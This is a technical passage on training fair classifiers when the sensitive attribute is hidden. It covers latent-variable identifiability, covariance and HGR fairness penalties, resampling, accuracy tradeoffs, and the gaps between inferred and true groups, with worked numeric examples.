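Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a related result about separating causes into different coordinates. Take any prior with a density under which the coordinates of Z are independent, and suppose there are at least two of them. There are then infinitely many invertible functions h such that h(Z) has the same distribution as Z and

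$$\frac{\partial h_i(z)}{\partial z_j}\neq 0\quad\text{for all } i,j \text{ and almost all } z .$$

Changing any one coordinate of Z changes every coordinate of h(Z). For any model with one coordinate for each cause, there is another that mixes all the causes in every coordinate and implies the same distribution for the recorded data. No method that uses only those data can distinguish the two models.

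The theorem concerns arbitrary models, and Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. To see whether existing methods did so, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets, with six settings of the main penalty and 50 random seeds for each setting. The random seed and the penalty setting seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to identify the good models without the true labels, which an analyst without S does not have.

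### Which ambiguities matter for fairness

Much of this ambiguity is harmless, because fairness only requires the predictions to be independent of Z. If h is invertible, Z and h(Z) contain the same information, so

$$f(X)\perp Z\iff f(X)\perp h(Z).$$

Swapping the labels of two classes, or rotating or stretching Z, therefore doesn't change the requirement. The parity gap is an absolute difference, so an analyst who knows that the two classes are men and women doesn't need to know which is which.

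This reasoning applies to the whole vector and to full independence. It does not protect an analyst who picks out one coordinate as "the sex coordinate", and it only partly protects the covariance penalty in FairWS. If a prediction has covariances of 0.1 and 0 with two coordinates, the penalty is 0.1, but rotating Z by 45 degrees makes both covariances 0.07 and raises the penalty to 0.14. If all the covariances are zero, they stay zero under a rotation but may not under a non-linear change of Z.

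Ambiguities are harmful when the alternative Z contains different information. Z might combine S with a variable outside Z in a way that hides S, or it might represent another cause.

### Auxiliary variables and mixture priors

Khemakhem and colleagues restore identifiability by adding a recorded variable u that changes the distribution of Z. Their prior p(z | u) makes the coordinates of Z independent given u.

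Suppose Z has two coordinates and u is one of two equally large regions. The coordinates have variances 4 and 1 in the first region, and 1 and 4 in the second. After Z is rotated by 45 degrees, the new coordinates have a covariance of 1.5 in one region and −1.5 in the other. These cancel when the regions are pooled, so an analyst without u would not notice the rotation. An analyst with u could see that the rotated coordinates violate the requirement of independence within each region.

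If u changes Z in enough different ways, and different values of Z always produce different expected features, the analyst can usually recover the coordinates of Z up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. If u shifts only the means, the coordinates may remain mixed. The guarantee also assumes unlimited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that such results do not show how large a sample must be.

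Whether a suitable u exists depends on the attribute. The ethnic mix of applicants differs a good deal between regions, but the ratio of women to men usually differs much less, so region is a more promising u for ethnicity than for sex. But wealth also varies by region, so the model may recover a coordinate for wealth as well.

The other option is to change the shape of the prior. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) uses a mixture of normal distributions, so Z forms clusters. If the decoder is an invertible network built from ReLU units (a common piecewise-linear type), the decoder and the distribution of Z are identifiable up to an affine transformation (a linear map plus a shift). This transformation is harmless here because it moves the clusters without changing which people belong to each one.

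This looks well suited to a hidden group with a few categories, but the theorem does not directly cover census or credit records, because an invertible function of a continuous Z cannot output a category such as marital status. Khemakhem and colleagues say that discrete data would need a separate theory.

### What the SRCVAE and FairWS graphs exclude

SRCVAE and FairWS both give Z a standard normal prior, without clusters or an auxiliary variable, so their protection against ambiguity has to come from their causal graphs.

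In Grari and colleagues' graph, Z must be independent of X_c, the features that S does not influence, so Z cannot merely copy age or native country. It also means X_c cannot act as the auxiliary variable u, because u must change the distribution of Z.

The graph does not rule out a Z whose meaning depends on X_c. Suppose that X_c records only whether an applicant is over 40, that half of applicants are, and that age is unrelated to sex. In the intended model, Z is a single number that is positive for men and negative for women. Reversing its sign for everyone over 40 gives a new Z that is positive for younger men and older women, and negative for younger women and older men. The new Z still has a standard normal distribution and is independent of age. The decoder receives age as an input, so it can undo the reversal and generate the same data. Every term in the SRCVAE objective has the same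 value as before.

This is a serious problem for fairness. Men make up half of the people with a positive Z and half of those with a negative Z, so a predictor that approves every man and no woman is independent of Z.

In practice, the intended version is probably easier to learn, because the decoder doesn't need to treat the two age groups in opposite ways. But this is a tendency of neural networks that the graph doesn't guarantee, and the findings on random seeds are a reason not to rely on it.

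In FairWS, only U, the second latent variable, can influence the non-proxy features. Replacing Z and U with their sum and difference would make these features depend on both new variables, which the graph forbids. The graph therefore rules out blending Z with any part of U that affects these features.

Z can still reverse its sign depending on the value of U, as it can with age in SRCVAE. It can also change places with any cause in U that affects only the proxies and the label. On the Adult dataset, the proxies are age, marital status and relationship status. A cause such as parental wealth affects education, which is not a proxy, so it has to go into U. Household type might affect only the proxies and income, in which case it fits the role of Z as well as sex does. It may fit better, because sex probably influences occupation, and FairWS allows only U to influence occupation.

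### The naming problem

Even if every condition for identifiability holds and the analyst recovers the parameters exactly, they have only found classes within which the proxies are independent. Those classes might be women and men, but they might also be ethnic groups, richer and poorer people, or people who live alone and people who live with a family. The data cannot show which, because the model's probabilities are the same whether the classes are labeled "sex" or "household type".

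In an experiment by Zhu and Wang, the best-fitting classes were far from the intended ones. The researchers fitted a two-class normal mixture to the three proxies in Adult and compared its classes with the true sexes. The AUC was 0.51, barely better than chance. FairWS reached 0.76 with the same proxies, so the proxies contained information about sex, but the mixture's classes represented something else. Zhu and Wang don't report what that was, though stage of life is a plausible guess, since all three proxies change with it. A normal density also describes marital status poorly, so a mixture designed for categories might have done better. The same approach gave AUCs of 0.52 and 0.54 on their other two datasets.

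Other hidden causes are easy to find. In *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026) describe a loan applicant whose zip code is related to both race and the local economy. If the town depends on one large factory that is about to close, the zip code is a legitimate sign of risk. They add a latent variable for such local conditions so that a lender can still use this information after removing the influence of race.

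Zheng and colleagues' latent variable is a hidden cause of a proxy and the label, and so is Z in SRCVAE. If the lender's records had no race column and the analyst fitted SRCVAE to infer race, Z could capture the local economy instead. The fairness penalty would then remove the information that Zheng and colleagues want to keep and might do little about race.

The recorded data alone cannot show which cause Z represents. The analyst needs either outside information about the groups, such as known labels for a few people, or a strong argument that only S could link the chosen proxies.

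### Correlated proxies and omitted features

An example with two hidden causes shows how the wrong class can emerge from a model that fits perfectly. Suppose three yes-or-no proxies depend on both the group S and wealth. Half of the population belongs to group 1, half is wealthy, and the two are unrelated. The probability of a "1" is the same for each proxy:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
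| Not wealthy | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Wealthy | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The proxies are independent within each of these four combinations, but not within group 1 as a whole, because its wealthy members tend to have a "1" on all three.

An analyst who knows nothing about wealth fits two classes. Each covariance is 0.0425, of which wealth contributes 0.04 and the group only 0.0025. Solving the earlier equations gives two classes of equal size, with probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29. This model reproduces the frequency of every pattern exactly. If the analyst assigns each person to their more likely class, the assignment matches wealth for 78% of people and the group for only 56%.

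No test of fit could detect the error, because three binary proxies supply seven equations and the model has seven unknowns. Additional proxies leave some equations for testing the model. With a fourth proxy of the same kind, two classes no longer fit exactly, but the analyst would need roughly 100,000 people to detect the discrepancy. Even then, the test would show only that there is more than one hidden cause, not which of them is S.

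Recording wealth solves much of the problem. If S does not influence wealth, the analyst can put wealth in X_c, which SRCVAE's decoder receives as an input. Among people with the same wealth, only the group makes the proxies vary together, so Z has to represent the group. Without the wealth column, wealth accounts for most of what the proxies share, so Z captures wealth, as it would capture race if race were missing from the Adult dataset.

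Even with wealth recorded, the covariance due to the group is so small that it takes about 28,000 people for it to reach twice its standard error. And if S influences wealth, for example because women have lower pay, wealth belongs in X_d instead. Z then has to help explain differences in wealth, including those that come from inheritance or luck and are unrelated to sex.

If Z has several coordinates and encodes both wealth and group membership, making the predictions independent of all of Z protects the group but also prevents the model from using wealth to predict repayment. If Z has only one coordinate, it may encode mainly wealth and leave the group unprotected.

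## Putting the inferred attribute into the training loss

After fitting the attribute model, the analyst freezes it and trains the predictor on the ordinary loss plus λ times a penalty D. The methods differ mainly in their choice of D, and the simplest choices can be computed by hand.

### An example with four people

Each person has an inferred probability a of belonging to group 1 and a current prediction f.

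| Person | a | f | Hard group | Gradient of the summed covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.4 |

Under hard assignment, the mean predictions are 0.70 in group 1 and 0.40 in group 0, a gap of 0.30. Soft assignment splits each person between the two groups, so the first person counts as 0.9 in group 1 and 0.1 in group 0. The means become 1.33/2 = 0.665 and 0.87/2 = 0.435, and the gap falls to 0.23.

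A covariance penalty uses the absolute value of

$$C=\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)(a_i-\bar a),$$

which is 0.100 + 0.015 + 0.015 + 0.100 = 0.23. In general, C is the probability-weighted gap multiplied by nā(1 − ā). That factor happens to be 1 here, but it would be 90 for 1,000 people with an average a of 0.1.

The derivative of C with respect to f_i is a_i − ā. Gradient descent therefore lowers the first two predictions and raises the other two, with the largest changes for people whose inferred group is most certain. Under hard assignment the gradients would be +0.5 and −0.5, so the prediction for a person with a = 0.51 would change as much as the prediction for one with a = 0.99.

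Suppose the ordinary loss is half the squared distance from the four original predictions. With λ = 0.1, the best predictions are 0.76, 0.57, 0.53 and 0.34, and C falls to 0.18. At λ = 0.46, they are 0.62, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.48, and C is zero. Raising λ further doesn't change the predictions. The hard-assignment gap is then −0.02, so reducing C to zero doesn't quite remove it.

A real predictor computes every prediction from the same weights, so training can't adjust each one separately. A gradient update that lowers the first person's prediction also lowers the predictions for people with similar features, whatever their value of a.

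### The covariance penalty in FairWS

Zhu and Wang apply the same idea to a latent vector. With j indexing the classes of Y and k the coordinates of Z, their penalty is

$$D=\sum_{k}\sum_{j}\left|\sum_i (f_{ij}-\bar f_j)(z_{ik}-\bar z_k)\right|.$$

The training algorithm draws a z for each person from the trained encoder, computes the cross-entropy plus λD, and updates only the predictor. When Y has two classes, the formula counts every covariance twice, because the two predicted probabilities sum to 1. The penalty for the four people above would be 0.46 if Z were equal to a.

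The inner sum is not divided by the number of people. If the code averages the cross-entropy, as most software does by default, doubling the batch size doubles the penalty relative to the loss. The penalty also depends on the scale of Z. On Credit Defaulter, Zhu and Wang used λ = 0.012 without the mutual-information term and 0.00042 with it (they also changed β), so a published λ is a poor starting point for another dataset. Dividing D by the number of people and standardizing each coordinate of Z would make λ easier to transfer.

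### Residuals and a cap on explained variance

For continuous outcomes, Lin and Booth replace the penalty with a limit. Their predictor combines the inferred probabilities â with the feature residuals û described earlier:

$$\hat y_i=\beta_0+\hat a_i^\top\alpha+\hat u_i^\top\beta.$$

Least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with â in the training data. The variance of the predictions therefore splits into a group part, αᵀS_Aα, and a residual part, βᵀS_Uβ, where S_A and S_U are the covariance matrices of â and û. The analyst minimizes the squared error subject to a cap ε on the group's share:

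$$\frac{\alpha^\top S_A\alpha}{\alpha^\top S_A\alpha+\beta^\top S_U\beta}\le\varepsilon.$$

If, without a cap, the inferred group contributes 0.09 to the variance and the other part contributes 0.41, the group accounts for 18% of the total. Setting ε = 0.05 roughly halves α, and ε = 0 removes the group part. An analyst can explain a 5% limit to a regulator much more easily than a λ of 0.012. When there are fewer features than people, standard quadratic programming also solves the problem directly.

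The cap doesn't carry over to yes-or-no labels, because the logistic function is curved. A score that is uncorrelated with â can still produce probabilities that are correlated with it. Lin and Booth therefore fit a logistic regression to â and û and penalize the probabilities π themselves:

$$\min_{\beta_0,\alpha,\beta}\;-\sum_i\big[y_i\log\pi_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-\pi_i)\big]+\lambda\left\|\hat A^\top(\pi-\bar\pi)\right\|_2 .$$

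The matrix Â has one column of probabilities for each group. With two groups the penalty is √2 times |C|, or 0.33 for the four people. Both terms are sums over people, so a given λ has roughly the same effect as the sample grows.

The gradient of this penalty reverses abruptly when the covariance crosses zero, which can make training oscillate. Lin and Booth smooth the penalty by adding a small constant δ to the squared norm before taking the square root. The gradient then shrinks gradually as the covariance approaches zero, but a little covariance remains after training.

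### The adversary in SRCVAE

Grari and colleagues penalize the HGR maximal correlation between the predictions and Z. Two networks estimate it as before, but they are called g and h here because f is the predictor:

$$\min_f\max_{g,h}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]+\lambda\,\widehat{\mathrm{HGR}}_{g,h}\big(f(X),Z\big).$$

Training alternates between the two sides:

1. The frozen encoder supplies 200 draws of Z for each person.
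2. The networks g and h take several steps that raise the correlation between g(f(X)) and h(Z).
3. The predictor takes a step that lowers its own loss plus λ times that correlation.

The repeated draws serve the same purpose as soft assignment. If Z were binary, the first of the four people would be assigned to group 1 in about 180 of 200 draws, and pooling everyone's draws would give a gap close to 0.23.

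For equalized odds, Grari and colleagues use two penalties, each with its own pair of networks:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]+\lambda_0\,\widehat{\mathrm{HGR}}\big(f(X),Z\mid Y=0\big)+\lambda_1\,\widehat{\mathrm{HGR}}\big(f(X),Z\mid Y=1\big).$$

The λ_0 term penalizes differences in false positive rates, and the λ_1 term penalizes differences in true positive rates. Setting λ_0 to zero therefore penalizes only violations of equal opportunity. When one label is rare, its adversary has little training data and may fit chance correlations.

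### What the penalties miss

Zero covariance guarantees only that the mean predictions match. Suppose everyone in group 0 has a prediction of 0.5, while half of group 1 has 0.9 and the other half 0.1. Both means are 0.5, so the covariance is zero. A lender that approves everyone above 0.6 approves half of group 1 and nobody in group 0. The HGR is 1 because a prediction's distance from 0.5 determines the group exactly.

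Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, built a fictional home-insurance dataset with the same weakness. Floor area varied with the policyholder's age along a curve but had no linear correlation with it. An ordinary network's prices also followed a clear curve with age, though their correlation with age was close to zero. Training with an HGR penalty made the average price almost constant across ages, at around €226, and raised the squared error by about 10%.

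Covariance also depends on scale. Halving every prediction's distance from the mean halves the covariance but leaves the ranking unchanged. The four people would have predictions of 0.675, 0.575, 0.525 and 0.425, and a lender with a cutoff at 0.55 would still approve the first two. The prediction loss limits this shrinkage but doesn't rule it out. Shrinking the predictions this way doesn't change HGR.

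An adversary detects more forms of dependence, but it is harder to train and its estimate is harder to trust. If g and h learn too slowly to track the predictor, the predictor can lower the estimated HGR by shifting the dependence into a form they haven't learned to detect. The gradient then changes direction once they learn it.

Estimates of the HGR also vary with the method. Grari, Ruf and colleagues trained a predictor with the penalty on a dataset of 1,994 US communities, then measured the remaining dependence in three ways and got 0.36, 0.17 and 0.10. An HGR figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the estimator, especially in small samples. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) uses Soft-HGR, a variant that avoids a constraint on the transformations that is difficult to enforce during training.

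Kernel penalties are a middle course, since they compare whole distributions without an adversary. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, use the divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{CS}}(p;q)=-\log\frac{\left(\int p\,q\right)^2}{\int p^2\int q^2},$$

where p and q are the distributions of predictions in the two groups. It is zero only if they are identical. The method assumes that S is known, but the kernel sums that estimate the divergence would also accept weights of a_i and 1 − a_i. Liu and colleagues count it as an advantage that, for normal distributions, this divergence never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence. That seems a weak argument, because a small value of the lesser quantity doesn't force the greater one to be small. The better reasons to use it are that it detects differences in shape and needs no second network, though someone still has to choose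 the kernel's width.

With a two-category attribute, it seems sensible to start with the covariance penalty on soft assignments and then compare the full distributions of predictions between the inferred groups. An adversary or a kernel penalty is worth the extra effort if the means match but the distributions don't.

### The penalty weight and the size of Z

On Adult, increasing λ from 0 to 0.5 raised SRCVAE's P-rule from 29.5% to 83.1%, with a slight loss of accuracy. Zhu and Wang varied λ between 0 and 0.05 on the same dataset and found that accuracy and both fairness gaps fell as λ rose. Both teams used people's true sex to plot these results. An analyst without those labels can see only that the dependence on Z falls.

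The number of coordinates in Z affects the two penalties differently. HGR is computed on the whole vector and stays between 0 and 1. The FairWS penalty sums a term for each coordinate, including coordinates unrelated to the group, which still have some covariance with the predictions by chance.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 people, the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the coordinates are standardized. A coordinate with a true correlation of 0.1 with the predictions contributes about 25 to each class's sum. An unrelated coordinate contributes about 6 by chance, so five of them add about 32, and more than half of the penalty would be noise. Grari and colleagues found that three or five coordinates work better than one with HGR, but because of this noise, the same may not hold for a summed covariance.

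### Resampling instead of a penalty

An analyst can also leave the loss alone and change how often each person appears in training. Amini, Soleimany and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure*, do this for face detection with a debiasing VAE. Its encoder outputs both the class prediction and a latent vector, and one loss trains everything together:

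$$c_1\,\ell(\hat y,y)+c_2\,\|x-\hat x\|+c_3\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

Here x̂ is the decoder's reconstruction of the image, and c_1 to c_3 are weights. At the start of each epoch, the algorithm encodes the training images and makes a histogram Q̂_k of each latent coordinate. It then samples images with probability

$$W(x)\;\propto\;\prod_k\frac{1}{\hat Q_k(z_k(x))+\alpha}.$$

Images with rare latent values appear more often. With one coordinate and two bins holding 90% and 10% of the data, α = 0.1 raises the rare bin's share of a batch to 36%, and α = 0.001 raises it to almost 50%. A very large α leaves the sampling unchanged.

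Amini and colleagues trained on 400,000 images, half of them faces, and tested on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. With α = 0.001, mean accuracy across four groups defined by sex and skin tone rose from 95.1% to 97.4%. The variance between the groups fell from 28.8 to 9.4, so the standard deviation fell from 5.4 to 3.1 percentage points. Accuracy for darker-skinned men improved most clearly but never reached that for lighter-skinned men.

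This is good evidence that resampling can help where a group does badly because it is rare. But nothing in the method reduces the dependence between predictions and Z, so there is no reason to expect parity. The lender in the earlier example already has 100 applicants in each group, so balancing the groups would leave the approval rates unequal. Rarity is also an imprecise sign of disadvantage. The images the algorithm sampled most frequently included some with darker skin, but also some with headwear, tilted heads and shadows. In a credit dataset, the rarest records might belong to very rich applicants or contain typing errors.

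A weighting aimed at parity would also have to use the label. Giving each person in group z with label y the weight P(z)P(y)/P(z, y) makes the inferred group and the label independent in the weighted data. For the lender, repayers in group 1 would get a weight of 1.25 and defaulters 0.83, and these weights would be swapped in group 0. This removes the benefit of using the group as a predictor, but unlike a penalty, the weighting does not depend on the model's predictions.

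### When the accuracy cost is large

Lin and Booth derive how much explanatory power residualization removes. In the simplest case a single feature x predicts y with slope β, and its means in the two groups differ by μ. The variance of x within each group is σ_e², the noise variance is σ_ε², and p is the share of group 1. In a large sample, the shares of variance explained before and after the adjustment are

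$$R_X^2=\frac{\beta^2\big(p(1-p)\mu^2+\sigma_e^2\big)}{\beta^2\big(p(1-p)\mu^2+\sigma_e^2\big)+\sigma_\varepsilon^2},\qquad R_U^2=\frac{\beta^2\sigma_e^2}{\beta^2\big(p(1-p)\mu^2+\sigma_e^2\big)+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

Dividing the second by the first gives the fraction of explanatory power that survives. It depends only on p and on d = μ/σ_e, the distance between the groups in standard deviations:

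$$\frac{R_U^2}{R_X^2}=\frac{1}{1+p(1-p)d^2}.$$

| Distance d | Kept, equal groups | Kept, 10% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 80% | 92% |
| 2 | 50% | 74% |
| 4 | 20% | 41% |

Weakly related features lose almost nothing, while strong proxies lose most of their value. This creates an awkward tension, because a single proxy needs a distance of 3.3 to identify two equal groups with 95% accuracy, and at that distance only 27% of its explanatory power survives. In one of Lin and Booth's simulations, with a distance of 6, the explained variance fell from 97% to 13%. (The paper gives the within-group variance as 2, but its reported limits match a value of 1, which is used here.)

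Accuracy falls less when the main predictors are unrelated to the group. Lin and Booth ran two simulations of yes-or-no outcomes, raising λ from 0 to 3 in each. When the feature with the largest coefficient was related to the group, error rates ranged from about 10% to 30%. When it was unrelated, they stayed between 18% and 25%. Only two of the three proxies in these simulations differ between the groups, so the mixture isn't identifiable and the inferred groups may not match the simulated ones. The formulas also assume that the analyst residualizes on the true S, and Lin and Booth leave the effect of estimation error to future work.

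In experiments with recorded attributes, the loss of accuracy varied widely. Grari, Ruf and colleagues' HGR penalty raised the squared error by 3% on motor-insurance claims, with driver's age as the attribute, but doubled it on data about crime in US communities. The initial HGR between the predictions and the attribute was 0.20 for insurance and 0.73 for crime, which fits the formulas. Yet the error also nearly doubled on US census tracts, where the initial HGR was only 0.21, so weak initial dependence doesn't guarantee a small increase in error.

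Part of the drop in accuracy is unavoidable under demographic parity. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that the two groups' error rates must sum to at least the difference between their base rates (the shares with Y = 1). A group's error rate can't be lower than the gap between its approval rate and its repayment rate. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other repay, and the lender approves both at the same rate, those gaps sum to at least 0.20, and so do the error rates.

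Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when base rates differ, a score that exactly satisfies both parity and equalized odds is unrelated to Y. Under equalized odds, repayers have the same score distribution in both groups, and so do defaulters. Each group's overall distribution mixes these two in proportion to its repayment rate. Parity requires the overall distributions to match, and with different repayment rates they can match only if repayers and defaulters have the same score distribution. An analyst should therefore choose one definition before building the loss, instead of adding a penalty for each.

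### Over-correction when Z contains the label

Zhao and Gordon's bound holds for any division of people into two groups, including an inferred one. If the encoder uses Y, the inferred groups can differ in repayment much more than the real ones, and the penalty then removes legitimate predictive information.

In the earlier example of applicants from one district, a is 0.56 for someone from the district when the label isn't used. With the label, it is 0.46 if they repaid and 0.66 if they defaulted. Hard assignment with the label therefore puts every repayer from the district in group 0 and every defaulter from the district in group 1. Everyone outside the district goes into group 0.

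| How the analyst forms the groups | Repayment in group 1 | Repayment in group 0 | Minimum sum of error rates under parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| True S | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Hard assignment, district only | 49% | 56% | 0.08 |
| Hard assignment, district and label | 0% | 65% | 0.65 |
| Soft assignment, district and label | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |

Using the label with hard assignment raises the minimum from 0.20 to 0.65. The inferred group 1 consists entirely of people who defaulted, and the penalty would push the lender to approve them as often as everyone else. Soft assignment avoids this because a correct posterior splits each person between the groups in the right proportions.

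It doesn't help if the posterior itself is wrong, as when SRCVAE's encoder copies Y into Z. If one coordinate of Z has a correlation of 0.9 with Y, then by the correlation bound used earlier, a predictor independent of Z can have a correlation of at most 0.44 with Y and explain at most 19% of its variance, however good the features are.

For demographic parity, the simplest remedy is to compute the penalty's posterior without Y. The predictor uses only X, so with exact posteriors its expected covariance with P(S = 1 | X) is the same as with P(S = 1 | X, Y). For equalized odds, the posterior needs Y because people with the same features but different labels have different chances of belonging to group 1.

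An analyst who keeps the label in the encoder can test whether Z copies it, without any group data, by training one model to predict Y from X and another to predict Y from X and Z. If S affects Y directly, the second model should perform somewhat better. A large improvement, such as a rise in AUC from 0.75 to 0.95, would be hard to attribute to sex or ethnicity and probably means that Z contains the label.

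## What fairness toward the inferred group guarantees for the real one

In one favourable case, fairness toward the inferred group carries over exactly to the real one. Whether a method falls under that case depends largely on which information is used to compute the posterior over group membership.

### The favourable case

Suppose a(x) is the correct probability that S = 1 given all the features the predictor uses. (Whether the data can deliver such a posterior is the identifiability question discussed earlier.) Knowing X fixes f(X), so

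$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\,S]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\,\mathbb{E}[S\mid X]\big]=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\,a(X)].$$

Since a and S also have the same mean,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f,a)=\mathrm{Cov}(f,S).$$

In a large sample, a covariance penalty computed from the probabilities therefore equals one computed from the true groups, even if a(x) predicts individual people's groups poorly.

Independence carries over as well. Among people with prediction t, the share who belong to group 1 is

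$$P(S=1\mid f=t)=\mathbb{E}[a(X)\mid f=t].$$

If f is independent of a, the right-hand side is the same for every t, so f is independent of S.

The converse is false, because decisions can be fair to the real groups and still depend on a. Suppose a takes the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the two outer values are equally common. A lender that approves only the people at 0.5 approves both groups at the same rate, yet the HGR between its decisions and a is 1, so a constraint on that HGR would rule the lender out. Drawing a group for each person with probability a avoids this problem, because the drawn group has the same joint distribution with f as S does.

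The derivation still works if the posterior uses more information than the predictor, such as the label, but not if it uses less. If the posterior a is incorrect and a* is the correct one, the error in the covariance is Cov(f, a* − a), which cannot exceed the product of the standard deviations of f and a* − a. With equal groups and half of all applicants approved, a posterior that is typically wrong by 0.1 could hide a parity gap of 0.20.

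### Equalized odds

For equalized odds, the same argument has to hold among people with the same label, so the posterior becomes a(x, y) = P(S = 1 | X = x, Y = y):

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f,S\mid Y=y)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(X),a(X,y)\mid Y=y\big).$$

Independence carries over in the same way for each label separately. A posterior computed without the label is enough if the group S and the label Y are independent given the features X. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) proves this for equal error rates and notes that the condition holds whenever the features determine either the group or the label.

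Leaving the label out of the posterior often does little harm. In the earlier district example, a lender that approves only applicants from outside the district has a TPR gap of 0.40, and the estimate without the label is 0.39.

But the error can also hide the gap entirely. Suppose two districts are the same size, and each has equal numbers from both groups. In district A, 90% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 repay, and in district B the figures are reversed. A lender that approves only district A approves 75% of the repayers in group 1 and 25% of those in group 0. If group membership is inferred without the repayment label, a(x) is 0.5 for everyone, so no gap appears.

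### SRCVAE's Theorem 1

Grari and colleagues offer a guarantee for their latent vector. Their Theorem 1 states that if Z contains S, then

$$\mathrm{HGR}(\hat Y,Z)\ge\mathrm{HGR}(\hat Y,S).$$

The theorem holds because HGR searches over all functions of Z, which include every function of S if S is part of Z. Grari and colleagues use it to argue that information about other hidden attributes in Z does not weaken the protection for S. That is correct if Z contains S, but whether it does is the question at issue.

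Taken literally, the condition almost never holds for an inferred Z. The encoder computes Z from the recorded data and random noise, so Z can determine a person's sex only if the recorded data already do.

A weaker condition would be enough. Suppose that Z accounts for every link between S and the features, so that S provides no further information about X once Z is known. Then

$$\mathrm{HGR}(\hat Y,S)\le\mathrm{HGR}(\hat Y,Z)\,\mathrm{HGR}(Z,S),$$

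and draws from a correct posterior give the same value of HGR(Ŷ, Z). SRCVAE's causal graph implies this condition, because no arrow leaves S. The guarantee is then only as good as the graph and the fitted posterior.

A small HGR can also leave a large parity gap. If the lender approves half of all applicants, an HGR of 0.2 allows a gap of 0.20 when the groups are equal in size and 0.33 when the minority is 10% of applicants.

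### When the attribute model sees less than the predictor

Lin and Booth's attribute model uses only the proxies, and the FairWS encoder uses only the proxies and the label. The predictor uses other features too. If W denotes the attribute model's inputs and a_W the correct posterior given W, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f,S)=\mathrm{Cov}(f,a_W)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(f,S\mid W)\big].$$

The penalty acts only on the first term. The second measures how predictions differ between the groups among people with the same W. Lin and Booth's proxies for Adult, for example, include age and marital status but not working hours. If married men work longer hours than married women of the same age, a predictor that uses working hours can favour the men, and the penalty will not measure that difference.

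*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) derives this bias for audits in which the analyst estimates a disparity by weighting each person's outcome by their group probabilities. The estimate is unbiased if the outcome is a function of features that the attribute model also uses. Otherwise it can be too high or too low.

One of their hypothetical lenders serves two neighbourhoods of 100 people. The richer one has 70 people from the advantaged group and 30 from the disadvantaged group, and the poorer one has the reverse. The lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood. In the richer one it approves 80% of the disadvantaged group and 70% of the advantaged group, and in the poorer one it approves 30% and 20%. Overall, it approves 55% of the advantaged group and 45% of the disadvantaged group, a gap of 10 percentage points. Weighting each person's outcome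 by their neighbourhood's group shares gives a gap of 18 points, because this estimate leaves out the differences between the groups within each neighbourhood.

With real mortgage data, the error was in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues used about 17 million US applications from 2011 and 2012 and inferred race only from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract. The weighted estimates were too small, as the formula implies if white applicants were more likely to get a loan than their neighbours from other groups.

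### Why hard assignment loses the guarantee

Converting a correct posterior to a group label breaks the derivation, because the label no longer has the right average among people with the same features. An appendix by Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, gives a counterexample with one feature between 0 and 1 and two equally large groups:

| Range of X | Share of group + | Share of group − | Assigned group |
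|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 80% | 0% | + |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0% | 60% | − |
| 0.75 to 1 | 20% | 40% | − |

Within each range, X is uniform. The predictor adds 0.3 to X when X is at most 0.5 and subtracts 0.2 otherwise. Its predictions are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8 in both assigned groups, so they are independent of the assignment. But 40% of group + and 60% of group − have predictions below 0.55, so a lender with a cutoff of 0.55 approves 60% of one real group and 40% of the other. Weighting by the posterior, which is 1/3 for the top range, recovers the whole 20-point gap.

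Their other counterexample starts with a predictor that takes the group as an input and is exactly fair when it receives the true group. They then replace the true group with the more likely one, and the share of people with a prediction of at least 0.625 becomes 25% in one group and 50% in the other. In their simulations, too, a correction based on hard assignment could not reach the fairness levels possible with the group probabilities.

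Regulators have used hard assignment. BISG estimates supported a $98 million penalty against a US auto lender, and critics objected that the method exaggerates disparities. Chen and colleagues show how that can happen. If the lender in the neighbourhood example approved everyone in the richer neighbourhood and no one in the poorer one, the true gap would be 40 points, but assigning everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group would give an estimate of 100. In the mortgage data, hard assignment overestimated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and a higher probability threshold for assigning a group usually made the overestimate larger.

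### Dilution, exaggeration and concealment

People often assume that errors in the inferred group merely shrink the visible disparity. This is true if predictions are independent of the assigned group Ŝ given the true one. The difference in mean predictions between the assigned groups is then the true difference multiplied by

$$P(S=1\mid\hat S=1)+P(S=0\mid\hat S=0)-1.$$

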